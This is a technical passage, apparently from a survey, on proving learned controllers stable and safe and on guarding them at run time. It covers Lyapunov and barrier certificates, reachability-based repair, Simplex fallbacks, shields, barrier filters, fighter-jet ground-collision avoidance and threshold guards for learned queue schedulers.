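| Plant | State variables | Certified share of box | Further pieces checked | Time | Time in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 88% | 12 | 1.8 s | 33 s |
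| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 8.4% | 17,940 | 2.7 s | – |
| Planar quadrotor, full state known | 6 | 1.0% | 154 million | 49 s | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor, distance sensor only | 8 | 0.11% | 2.7 billion | 0.8 hours | 8.9 hours |

A planar quadrotor is a simplified drone that moves only in a vertical plane. In the last row, four of the variables describe the drone and the other four describe the error in its estimate of the first four. Without the boxes from training, the verifier had not finished this case after 12 hours.

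The small percentages in the lower rows are partly an effect of dimension. An eight-dimensional box that is 43 per cent as wide as another along every axis has only 0.11 per cent of its volume. For the same reason, the region for the last plant is 164 times larger by volume than in 2024 but less than twice as wide on average. Even so, an operator who wants the guarantee has to start the drone inside that region, and most of the box lies outside it.

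Li and colleagues obtain larger regions by choosing training states more carefully. In a box with many dimensions, nearly all random states lie outside the region of attraction and help little in locating its edge. To address this, they use a theorem by Zubov to give each state a score. They add up the distance from the target along the state's whole future trajectory, then compress the total onto a scale from 0 to 1. A trajectory that settles quickly enough has a finite total and scores below 1, while one that never settles scores 1, so the true edge of the region is where the score reaches 1.

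In the first stage, a network learns this score while the controller improves. The program draws some training states from inside the current estimate of the region and others from near its edge or beyond. It enlarges the box when converging trajectories pass outside it. The second stage removes the remaining violations by counterexample search.

For the cart and pole, this produced a certified region about 330 times the volume of the best earlier one, and the proof took 21 hours. For plants with two variables, the proofs took under four seconds each, compared with two minutes to eleven hours for dReal, an older general-purpose solver. The certificates guarantee that trajectories enter a small set around the target and stay there, which is slightly weaker than convergence to the target.

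Li and colleagues report a region 150,000 times larger than before for the six-variable quadrotor, but they have no full proof for it. A search found no violations in that region. They did prove that trajectories starting in a smaller set never leave that set, and the proof took 58 hours. For the twelve-variable drone, the evidence is over a million simulated trajectories, all of which converged.

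### Policies that someone has already trained

Many engineers want a certificate for a controller they have already trained with reinforcement learning. The value function, which estimates the total future cost from each state, is a natural candidate for V. But reinforcement learning algorithms usually discount future costs, multiplying the cost k steps ahead by γᵏ with γ below 1, and a discounted value function need not decrease along a stable trajectory.

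*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) gives an example in which the standard method cannot prove that a stable loop is stable. The plant is x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with a cost of x² + u² per step. The optimal controller stabilises this plant whenever the discount factor γ is above one third, but the standard method, which adds a correction term to the value function, proves stability only for γ above 0.81.

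Long and colleagues relax the condition so that V may rise for a while, provided that a weighted average of its next few values is below its current value. For example, if V goes from 1 to 1.3 and then to 0.4, the ordinary condition fails at the first step. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.58, so the relaxed condition holds. Averaging over two steps lowers the provable threshold for γ to 0.62, and longer horizons bring it closer to one third. This suits tasks such as swinging up a pendulum with a weak motor, where the pendulum has to move back and forth to gain energy before it can reach the top.

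They trained certificates for existing policies on the pendulum and on a cart that swings up a pole, using horizons of 15 and 20 steps. The condition held at all 10,000 states sampled for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart. If the samples are independent, finding no violations in 10,000 states gives 95 per cent confidence that violations occupy less than about 0.03 per cent of the sampled space. That is useful evidence about a typical state, but a feedback loop may keep returning to the same small part of the space, and a violation there would matter far more than its size alone would indicate.

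Long and colleagues obtained formal proofs when they trained the controller and certificate together over horizons of up to three steps. The pendulum's certified region grew from 42.9 to 89.6 units of area, and the planar quadrotor's grew by about 10 per cent. Verification took longer because the verifier had to bound several future states at once. The relaxed condition also weakens the safety guarantee. A trajectory can temporarily leave the certified region before it converges, and the proof guarantees only that it stays within the larger box that the verifier examined. If that box contains a forbidden area, a separate proof must show that trajectories avoid it.

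### The proof depends on the plant model

Every certificate so far applies to a network combined with a specific set of equations for the plant. The proof in the two-neuron example assumes a growth factor of 1.2, so it doesn't show what happens at other values. The same controller still works if the real factor is 1.4, but at 1.6 a negative deviation grows by 10 per cent at each step.

A designer who knows the likely range of error can include it in the proof. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, note that several earlier methods assume exact dynamics without disturbances. Their method instead requires V to decrease even under the worst disturbance within a known bound, which may vary with the state. The guarantee then takes the same form as the earlier one for a controller with a bounded error. In the two-neuron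 loop, a disturbance of at most d at each step leaves the state within about 3.3d of zero.

This makes training and verification harder. Wei and colleagues compensate by using networks whose outputs cannot change faster than a preset rate, which gives the verifier tighter bounds but restricts the functions the networks can represent. They tested the method in simulation on six plants, including a quadrotor and a robot arm. The method does not supply the bound on the disturbance, and certificates can fail after deployment if the plant drifts outside that bound.

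### Following the loop forward in time

The best-known early proofs about a learned controller concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers compressed a lookup table of about two gigabytes into 45 small networks of 300 ReLU neurons each. The networks use the relative position, headings and speeds of two aircraft to score five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver, Reluplex, that proved that particular networks obey rules such as "if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn." It also found an input on which one network broke an expected rule.

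These proofs covered only single instructions and left out the motion of the aircraft, so they could not establish that two aircraft following the advice would stay apart.

Reachability analysis tracks how the closed loop moves over time. It begins with a set of possible starting states and computes a set containing every state the loop could reach one step later, then repeats the calculation from that new set. If none of these sets touches the forbidden area, the loop is safe for that many steps. If a new set also fits inside the previous one, the loop is safe forever. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) also bound the states the plant passes through between control updates, because a vehicle could cross a forbidden area between two updates even if it is safe at both.

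The reachable set can't be computed exactly in general, because for sufficiently broad classes of systems that mix continuous motion with switching, no algorithm can decide whether a forbidden state is reachable. Programs therefore compute a simpler set that is certain to contain the real one, but the excess can build up. For example, a loop with two state variables might rotate the state by 45 degrees around the target at every step and bring it a fifth closer. A square of starting states would then shrink to about a tenth of its width in ten steps. But if the program stores each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes, it needs a box 1.41 times as wide to hold each rotated square. The computed box therefore grows by 13 per cent a step, and after ten steps it is 3.4 times as wide as it began and about 32 times as wide as the real set. The program might report a possible collision even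 though every real trajectory is heading for the target.

Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes does not remove this effect, but each box has less excess in absolute terms and so can stay clear of the forbidden area for longer. As in branch-and-bound, splitting multiplies the number of pieces to check. Kresse and colleagues note that benchmarks in this field are usually low-dimensional, and they take the motion models for two of their three tests from AINNCS, a competition for control loops that contain neural networks.

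A barrier function can be verified by checking its rate condition over the safe set, without following the loop step by step. In continuous time, this check requires bounds on a network's slope as well as its value, and the slope is a product of one term from each layer. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces each product with straight-line bounds. For example, if p and q both lie between 0 and 1, pq is never below p + q − 1 or above p. This method can verify larger networks than the general-purpose solvers used in earlier work.

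If their condition holds, every state in the certified set has an available control that keeps the plant safe. A particular learned controller may not choose that control, so these functions are often used inside runtime filters.

### Repairing a controller that fails

Retraining a controller that fails verification changes it everywhere and may introduce new faults. Blocking only the last action before a violation is often too late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from an obstacle, it is still in a safe state, but no action can prevent the crash because the car should have braked earlier.

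Kresse and colleagues' program, ReachECO, looks for that earlier mistake. It runs reachability analysis forwards until it finds a possible violation, then searches for other actions that would avoid it. If none exists, it goes back one step and looks for an action that stays safe for one step more. Once it has a set of workable alternatives, a solver looks for a single controller that satisfies them all while staying close to the original, and the analysis resumes from the earliest affected step. The method always terminates, either with a certified controller or with the answer "unknown".

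The clearest test is adaptive cruise control, where a car must avoid hitting a slower one ahead. The starting states covered about 96 per cent of those in the test range from which full braking would still prevent a crash. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and certified them as safe for unlimited time. This averaged 2 seconds when Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact set of states from which a crash was unavoidable, and 19 seconds when ReachECO had to find such states itself, with full braking as the only replacement action. The repair also raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Retraining with a method given only the collision states left every controller unsafe in at least one test run.

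A second example, Car2D, shows the drawback of loose bounds. The original controller caused no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO obtained a certificate in 42 seconds by changing the action in 39 small cells of the state space, several of which simulated trajectories almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the repair removed a rare fault or only satisfied an overcautious analysis. The difference hardly matters here because so few cells changed, but the same caution could greatly reduce performance in a larger system.

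The method needs controllers that apply one fixed action throughout each cell. Kresse and colleagues use networks that convert exactly into Boolean circuits, and the repair becomes a small additional circuit that leaves all other cells unchanged. In most of the other proofs, the network is a formula over real numbers, while the processor in a vehicle rounds the result of every multiplication. A loop with some margin tolerates rounding like any other small controller error, but a certificate that barely holds leaves no such margin. These Boolean circuits do no rounding, so the proof covers the same logic that runs in the device, although it still relies on a model of the plant.

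Mistakes in verification software have caused more trouble in published work than rounding has. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier proof for a vertical take-off aircraft missed parts of the region it claimed to cover, and training no longer succeeded once they corrected the code. Li and colleagues found that two earlier methods for continuous-time plants set the wrong control at the target, so the loop could not rest there and the convergence proofs were unsound. Formal verification therefore depends on the verifier and the written condition being correct. Both are easier to check than a network, but they still need checking.

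### Congestion control

The closest this kind of verification has come to load control is in internet congestion control. A congestion controller decides how fast a computer sends packets, using measurements such as delay and packet loss, and the plant includes the queue at the busiest link on the route. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) combined a neural-network verifier with model checking, which examines a system's possible sequences of states. It proved some natural requirements for learned policies in congestion control, video streaming and job scheduling, and found specific scenarios that violated others. *C3* (2024) added verification to training by rewarding congestion controllers for good certified behaviour over whole ranges of inputs.

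A proof about one sender does not by itself bound the queue. Suppose a verifier has shown that a learned sender cuts its rate by at least 10 per cent per round trip whenever the delay is high. Two such senders share a link that can carry 100 packets a millisecond, and each is sending 80. With a round trip of 50 milliseconds, their combined rate drops below the link's capacity after five round trips, by which time about 7,800 packets are waiting. The queue then starts to shrink. But if another sender joins at a rate of 80 every five round trips, the combined rate soon stays above 100, and the queue grows without limit even though every sender behaves as the verifier proved it would.

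A stability proof would therefore need a model of the other traffic, just as a drone's certificate needs a model of its motion, and traffic is harder to predict. The proof would also have to cover backlogs of any length, while bound propagation checks only a bounded box. A designer could verify a learned gate for backlogs of up to, say, 10,000 requests and add a fixed rule that rejects any request beyond that. The rule alone would keep the backlog finite, and the proof about the network would only describe how well the gate performs below the limit.

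## Guarding a learned controller in a physical system

A fixed rule that rejects every request beyond a set backlog keeps a queue finite whatever the learned gate does. Many engineers want similar protection for vehicles and machines. They use the learned controller without proving it safe and add a guard, a small trusted component that checks each action before it reaches the plant and overrides any that could lead to harm.

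*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, makes the case for guarding a learned controller. The proof about the guard does not involve the learned controller, so it gets no harder as the network grows, and nobody has to repeat it after retraining. A certificate for a whole network covers only one set of weights and takes a great deal of computation beyond about eight state variables. The guard also has less to do, because it only has to keep the plant out of forbidden states, not make it perform its task well.

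Testing can't replace such a proof where the standards are strictest. In commercial aviation, a failure is considered "extremely improbable" if it is expected about once in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to log that many hours.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture consists of an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple verified fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it began as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update them while the system ran.

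The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the plant is still in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a recoverable state. The car in the earlier braking example needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the fallback starts braking 38 metres from an obstacle, a tenth of a second too late, the car hits it at about 4.5 metres per second.

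The monitor also needs a margin for the time between its checks. Suppose it checks ten times a second and the learned controller can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. By the next check, the car may have covered 2 metres and reached 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 41.2 metres to stop. A monitor that allows for the worst possible action must therefore switch when about 43.2 metres remain. One that examines the proposed action can wait longer before switching if the action is safe. For example, a car that holds its speed can safely continue until 42 metres remain.

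A designer must prove that the fallback keeps the plant inside the recoverable set and that the monitor always switches before the plant leaves it. For a linear fallback, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the recoverable set as an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, which is a level set of a Lyapunov function. The monitor then needs only a state measurement and a few multiplications at run time. The proof assumes an accurate plant model. It also assumes a working guard, because the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller.

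The fallback has to keep the system safe, but it doesn't have to complete the learned controller's task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. For example, a fallback that brakes a car to a standstill keeps it from hitting an obstacle, even though the car doesn't reach its destination.

A common objection is that the system may chatter. If the monitor returns control as soon as the state is back inside the boundary, the learned controller may push the state straight out again, and the two controllers can alternate many times a second and wear out the actuators. The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. For example, the monitor in the car could take over at 43 metres but hand back control only once the gap exceeds the stopping distance by 10 metres.

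Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested Simplex on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They computed recoverable sets in advance for simple path-following controllers, which took about 100 minutes per configuration on a laptop. They then injected faults by reversing the untrusted controller's steering command. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the monitor looked one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path.

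On the real robot, the same look-ahead failed in every configuration, with maximum deviations of 5.4 to 11.4 metres. The equations in the proof left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking 15 steps ahead kept the robot within 0.7 metres in every test, while looking 10 steps ahead still allowed three violations. The researchers found these look-ahead lengths by experiment, so the proof does not cover them.

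They also used the guard with a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. Over three runs on an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 12 steps, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The guard intervened about once per run, not counting activations at the start and end of the track. The runs show that the arrangement works on real hardware, but three are too few to establish a failure rate. The computation took an average of 0.03 milliseconds per decision and at most 4.1, out of a 50-millisecond control period.

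Another objection is that guards are too conservative. In the simulations with a single fallback, the monitor took over when the robot was on average only about 0.4 metres from its path, less than half the permitted distance. Jäger and colleagues made the monitor less conservative by giving it two fallbacks and by requiring recovery only on the kinds of bend ahead of the robot, instead of on every possible bend. The second fallback raised the average switching distance only slightly, to 0.44 metres.

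### Shields computed from a finite model

A shield usually lets the learned controller select actions but removes individual actions from its choices. To build one, engineers need a finite model of the plant, which lists its states, the available actions and every state that each action might lead to. They write the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, such as "the car never enters a wall" or "once the doors open, the train stays still until they close". If a rule depends on the past, a program adds a small amount of memory to the model, such as a record of whether the doors are open.

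The program then treats control as a game against the environment. It first removes every state in which every action could immediately break the rule. Next, it removes every state in which every action could lead to a removed state, and it repeats this step until there are no more states to remove.

Suppose a car moves along a track of cells towards a wall, and its speed, in cells per step, can change by at most one at each step. At speed 2 with no free cells ahead, even the slowest move hits the wall, so the program removes that state. At speed 3 with two free cells ahead, even braking to speed 2 takes the car to the state just removed, so the program removes this state too. At speed 3 with three free cells ahead, the car can brake to rest in the last free cell. The program therefore keeps this state, but the shield permits only braking there.

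From every surviving state, at least one action keeps the system in a surviving state whatever the environment does. The shield therefore always leaves the controller a permitted action, as long as the model is right. Within the model, it blocks an action only if allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. At run time, the shield looks up the permitted actions in a table. The designer has to show that the finite model includes everything the real plant can do. For example, a car on an icy road may not slow by one cell per step as the model assumes, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

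*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) extends shields to rules about how the plant moves. Braking that avoids a wall may still injure a passenger, so a designer may want to limit speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The method computes these from recent positions. If a car is at cells 0, 3, 6 and 7 on successive steps, its speeds are 3, 3 and 1, its accelerations 0 and −2, and its jerk −2.

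A limit on the kth derivative of position, where speed is the first derivative and acceleration the second, involves k + 1 successive positions. Cano and colleagues show that a shield needs to store only the k most recent positions, because the proposed move supplies the next one, and they prove that in some games a shorter memory is not enough. The worst-case computation still grows as the number of possible positions to the power k + 1. To reduce it, their program solves the game for the lowest-order limit first and discards losing sequences before it considers the next derivative.

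On a grid of 41 by 41 positions, the level-by-level method cut the computation from 40 seconds to 1.4. On a grid of about 65,000 positions, it was the only method to finish within the one-minute limit, taking 24 seconds. In a similar case with faster moves and slightly looser limits, the early levels ruled out almost nothing and no method finished. In simulation, vehicles with higher-order shields drove more slowly and took longer to finish. Some of that delay is intended, since a limit on jerk rules out abrupt driving.

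### Barrier-function filters

A barrier-function filter changes an action by as little as it can. It requires the barrier function h, which is zero on the boundary of the safe set, to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive rate constant. The plant may approach the boundary, but it must slow down as it gets closer.

Suppose a vessel must stay below 100 degrees, so h is 100 minus the temperature, and suppose γ is 0.5 per second. At 95 degrees h is 5, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 degrees a second. If the learned controller outputs a rate of 4, the filter computes the rate u that minimises (u − 4)² subject to u ≤ 2.5, which is 2.5. An output of 1 would pass unchanged. At 99 degrees the limit is 0.5 degrees a second, and at 100 it is zero.

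This problem is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints. With one control and one limit, the solution is the smaller of two numbers. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026) derive the equivalent formula for an object approaching a wall in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*. With several controls, a solver has to find the answer in every control period. That is quick if the plant's equations are linear in the control, but otherwise the program may be much harder to solve and its running time difficult to bound.

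How often the filter updates matters because the proof assumes continuous correction. If it updates only every three seconds, a rise of 2.5 degrees a second takes the vessel from 95 to 102.5 degrees before the next update. In this example, the filter has to update at least every two seconds.

The hardest thing to prove is that the program always has a solution. Suppose the controller can't set the rate of rise directly, but can change it by at most 1 degree per second each second. The condition on dh/dt then doesn't contain the control. The standard remedy, which Moon and colleagues describe, is to define a second function, h₂ = dh/dt + γh, and impose a rate condition on that too. The guarantee then covers only states where h and h₂ are both at least zero. When the vessel is at 95 degrees and heating by 4 degrees a second, h₂ is −1.5, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, although it is still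 five degrees below its limit.

When the temperature is 95 degrees and rising by 2.5 degrees per second, h₂ is zero. To keep h₂ from falling, the controller would have to reduce the rate of rise by 1.25 degrees per second every second, but full cooling can reduce it by only 1. The filter's quadratic program therefore has no solution, even though full cooling would stop the rise at about 98.1 degrees, which is within the safe limit.

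A better barrier function avoids this by accounting for the actuator's limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the exact boundary for this type of plant, which is the same stopping-distance rule as for the car. Here it allows any rate v for which v²/2 is at most the remaining margin, so at 95 degrees the limit is 3.2 degrees a second. For more complicated plants, finding a barrier function that accounts for the actuator's limits remains an open problem. Many designers therefore add a penalized slack term, which lets the solver violate the constraint. The program then always has a solution, but that solution may be unsafe.

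Sources disagree about whether these filters chatter. Hobbs and colleagues write that they eliminate chatter because their output varies smoothly, while Jäger and colleagues report that small fluctuations near the boundary can switch the constraint on and off rapidly. In the temperature example, the output has no jump, and an error of 0.2 degrees in the reading changes the permitted rate by only 0.1. The same error might make a Simplex monitor switch from heating to full cooling. Filters that act on acceleration are more sensitive. In Moon and colleagues' second wall example, the filter multiplies any error in the measured speed by 5, so a noisy sensor could produce rapid corrections.

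An outside event can also push the plant out of the safe set, as when another car cuts in and leaves too small a gap. Moon and colleagues address this with two boundaries, a preferred one and a failsafe one beyond it. Their constraint acts like a spring that stiffens under compression, so the correction grows without limit near the failsafe boundary. They prove that the plant stays inside the failsafe boundary even after crossing the preferred one. However, real actuators can't supply an unlimited correction, and the paper's introductory examples leave out actuator limits.

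### Accepting an action only if a safe backup remains

A predictive filter checks each proposed action without needing a map of the safe set. It predicts the state the action would lead to, then simulates a backup manoeuvre from that state. It accepts the action only if the whole manoeuvre avoids the forbidden states and ends in a backup set, a small set of states where the plant can remain safely for ever. If the check fails, the filter carries out the backup manoeuvre it approved at the previous step.

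Safety follows by induction. The plant starts with an approved backup, and at each step the filter either accepts an action that leaves another approved backup available or follows the current backup.

The condition on the final state is essential. Braking at full strength from 20 metres per second, the car covers 17.5 metres in the first second. A filter that simulated only that second would predict no collision with an obstacle 30 metres away, although the car could no longer stop in time. If the manoeuvre has to end at a standstill, the simulation must run for the full four seconds. It then includes the collision, so the filter rejects the action.

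The designer has to prove only that the plant can stay in the backup set. For a car, this can be the set of stationary positions off the road. Aeroplanes can't stop in mid-air, so their designers use circular holding patterns, and spacecraft can use safe orbits. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a larger backup set takes more work in advance but allows shorter simulations, which are less sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

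The fallback controller no longer needs a proof of its own, because the filter checks each manoeuvre before relying on it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such an architecture is safe when neither controller is verified. In one case study, neural networks control groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the run-time checks provably prevent collisions.

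These checks must finish within the control period. A single simulated trajectory is usually quick to compute, but accounting for disturbances requires reachability analysis, and Jäger and colleagues report that tight reachability calculations are usually too slow to run online for nonlinear plants. A filter that runs out of time can still use its previous backup, but it then interrupts the learned controller without a physical reason.

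### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

A guard that works this way has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path of one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre itself.

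In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was radioing him to recover when Auto GCAS took control and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The rescue shows a guard overriding the main controller in service, though one case doesn't give a success rate.

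The designers ranked preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a component it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Any guarantee therefore excludes some situations in which an aircraft can hit the ground. The designers accepted this because an unwanted manoeuvre can also be dangerous.

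They also measured how much caution pilots would tolerate. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At the student's average rate of descent, an aircraft loses about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so a conservative guard can reduce safety as well as performance.

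It is less certain how well this experience carries over to learned controllers. The guard's logic doesn't depend on who is flying, which is why Hobbs and colleagues use it as a model for autonomous systems. But a trained pilot is almost never on course to hit the ground, so Auto GCAS rarely has to act, whereas a learned controller might trigger its guard every few minutes.

### Data-centre cooling

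Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported in 2018 that a learned system was controlling the cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discarded combinations that broke the operators' safety limits or whose predicted effects were too uncertain, and the data centre's own control system checked the chosen settings again before applying them. Operators could take back control at any time. The companies reported average energy savings of around 30 per cent, and said they had deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range even though this reduced the savings.

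In 2022, DeepMind and Google published results from a trial with the building-equipment company Trane at two further facilities. By the companies' own figures, the savings were about 9 and 13 per cent. The checks test whether settings lie within limits, but they do not prove that the plant will stay safe after every permitted sequence of settings. Cooling leaves room for error, though, because a large building generally warms slowly enough for a conventional controller to take over.

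### Learners that rely on the guard

A guard also affects what the learned controller learns. In the temperature example, proposals of 2.5, 4 and 10 degrees a second have the same result at 95 degrees, because the filter cuts the larger ones to 2.5. If training rewards only results, it doesn't favor the safe proposal over the other two. The controller can then keep pushing the plant against the boundary of the safe set, where even a small error in the guard's model or sensors matters most. Adding the guard only after training causes a different problem, because the guard then alters the controller's actions in ways that didn't occur during training.

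Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, keep the guard in place during training and penalise the squared difference between the proposed action and the corrected one. In the temperature example, the penalty would be 1.5² = 2.25 for a proposal of 4 and zero for a proposal of 2.5. A simulated four-legged robot trained this way fell less often than robots trained without a guard or with a guard that looked only one step ahead, both when its actions were noisy and when something pushed it.

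The guard is a group of neural networks that predict whether the robot will stay upright for the next half second. It has not been proved safe, and a slack term lets it relax its constraint when the networks disagree. Doubling the prediction time to one second tended to make the results worse, partly because the guard became too cautious in conditions it had not been trained on.

A proven guard would keep the plant safe with either kind of learner, as long as its assumptions held. But Hobbs and colleagues write that a guard is meant to add to confidence in the main controller, not to substitute for that confidence. They suggest recording how long the guard is in control. If that time rises after retraining, the new controller depends more on its guard, even if the plant has never left the safe set.

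## Guarding learned admission and scheduling decisions

A guard can usually leave a learned scheduler in charge while the queues are short, even if it schedules badly, and take over once the backlog passes a fixed limit. It can wait because, as long as arrivals stay inside the capacity region, a stable scheduling rule can clear a backlog of 10,000 jobs as surely as one of 100, although it takes longer. A guard on a car has less leeway, since it has to take over while there is still room to brake.

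### Handing over when the backlog grows

The learned policy chooses which queues to serve while the total number of waiting jobs is at most a threshold, H. Above H, a policy with a known stability proof, such as MaxWeight, chooses instead.

In the earlier single queue, a packet arrives in each slot with probability 0.45 and the server completes one with probability 0.5. Suppose the learned policy is as bad as possible and never serves anything, and the guard checks the backlog after each arrival, with H = 100. The backlog climbs to 100, and from then on the guard runs the server whenever it exceeds 100. Above 100 the drift is −0.05, the same as in the ordinary queue, so the Foster–Lyapunov theorem still applies. The only change is that the finite set F now contains every backlog up to 100 instead of just the empty queue. The mean backlog is 104.5 packets, compared with 4.5 for a server that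 never idles.

Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024), in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*, prove the general result for networks of queues. Let q be the total backlog and V a Lyapunov function of the queue lengths. They assume that the fallback policy satisfies

E[V(next) − V(now)] ≤ −(1 + q) + B·1(S),

where B is a constant and 1(S) equals 1 in some finite set S of states and 0 elsewhere. Now combine S with the states in which the learned policy acts. Outside this combined set the fallback is in charge, so V falls by at least 1 + q on average. The combined set has finitely many states, and only a limited number of packets can arrive in one slot, so inside it V can't rise by more than some constant even if every server idles. Replacing B with a larger constant covers that rise. The guarded policy therefore satisfies the same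 kind of inequality as the fallback, which implies a finite long-run average backlog.

Like the proofs for guards on physical plants, this proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it holds even while the network is still learning on the live system. However, it requires the region where the learned policy is in control to be finite in every direction. If a guard monitored only one of two queues, the learned policy would stay in control no matter how long the other queue grew.

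The guarantee does little to limit delay. In the single-queue example, the mean time a packet spends in the system rises from 10 slots to 232. A smaller H limits this increase but leaves fewer decisions to the learned policy.

Retries put a firmer limit on H. In the earlier retry example, clients began to time out once 200 requests were waiting. Handing over at a backlog of 1,000 would be too late, because by then the retries exceed the server's capacity and no scheduling rule can keep up. Like the car, such a system has a point of no return, and H has to be well below it.

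### Choosing the fallback

Wigmore and colleagues use MaxWeight as the fallback when jobs leave after one service, and BackPressure when jobs pass through several queues. BackPressure favours a queue that is much longer than the next one on the route.

These rules do not suit every system. *Markov Decision Processing Networks* (2025) describes a class of networks in which MaxWeight does not stabilise every load in the capacity region. A fallback can waste capacity when a server loses a slot each time it changes queues. With two queues of nearly equal length, MaxWeight changes queues after almost every job and spends about half its time switching, while a policy that serves long batches loses very little. A guard that handed over to MaxWeight in this case could make a growing backlog grow faster. The designer has to prove that the fallback is stable for the actual network and load, because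 the guarded system's stability guarantee depends on that proof.

### Learning inside the limit

The early work on this design aimed to reduce delay, since rules such as MaxWeight keep queues finite but do not generally minimize their length. *RL-QN* (2020), by Liu, Xie and Modiano, estimates from data how the queues respond to each action, then computes the best policy for a version of the system in which each queue can hold at most U jobs. It uses that policy while the queues are short and a known stable policy otherwise. To collect data, it also runs some episodes in which it acts at random while the queues are short, and these episodes become rarer over time.

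Liu and colleagues prove that the average backlog in late episodes exceeds the optimum by at most order Uᵐ/eᵁ, for some fixed exponent m. As U grows, the queues leave the learned region exponentially less often, while the extra backlog from each excursion grows only as a power of U.

This result requires three conditions besides a stable fallback. The best policy for the bounded copy must itself have negative drift. Some policy must be able to move the system between any two backlogs in a time that grows at most polynomially with the distance between them. Small errors in the estimated probabilities must not change which policy is best. An operator who wants only stability can do without these three conditions, which concern how close the learner gets to the optimum.

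In simulations of two queues sharing one server, the average backlog was 2.38 jobs with U = 5 and 2.24 with U = 10, and raising U to 20 did not reduce it further. With U = 8, the backlog was 23.1 per cent lower than under a rule that always serves the longest queue, but the learned policy used 17 per cent more computing time. The learned policy only matched the fallback at a heavily loaded network switch, where the fallback was already close to optimal.

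The computation grows quickly with the number of queues. Ten queues that each hold up to 10 jobs have about 26 billion states. For a ten-queue test, Liu and colleagues therefore used the known best policy, which serves the non-empty queue with the highest service rate, and learned only the rates. The average backlog fell from 7.6 to about 6.

Wigmore and colleagues replaced this computation with a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning on the running system. Without a guard, this training can fail through what they call the extrapolation loop. When the backlog grows longer than any in the training data, the network makes poor decisions, which lengthen the backlog and move it even further outside the training data. The guard prevents this loop because the network only has to act on a finite set of backlogs.

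Any finite threshold gives stability, but the choice affects how fast the network learns. To set it, they ran the fallback alone, measured the average change in V at each backlog, and put the threshold where V began to fall by more than 0.1 per step. With four users, this gave 22 packets from smoothed measurements and 44 from the raw data, so the estimate is sensitive to noise. They also suggest raising the threshold as the network improves, but warn that if it rises too fast, the backlog may keep growing with it. The stability proof assumes a fixed region, so a designer who lets the threshold rise should also cap it.

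The tests covered four simulated networks, with five runs each. Without a guard, two reinforcement-learning methods let the backlog grow without limit in all but one network, which even random decisions could stabilise. With the guard, the average backlog over the whole run was lower than under MaxWeight or BackPressure in all four networks. The better of the two guarded algorithms needed about 100,000 time steps to overtake the fallback in two networks and about 300,000 in the other two.

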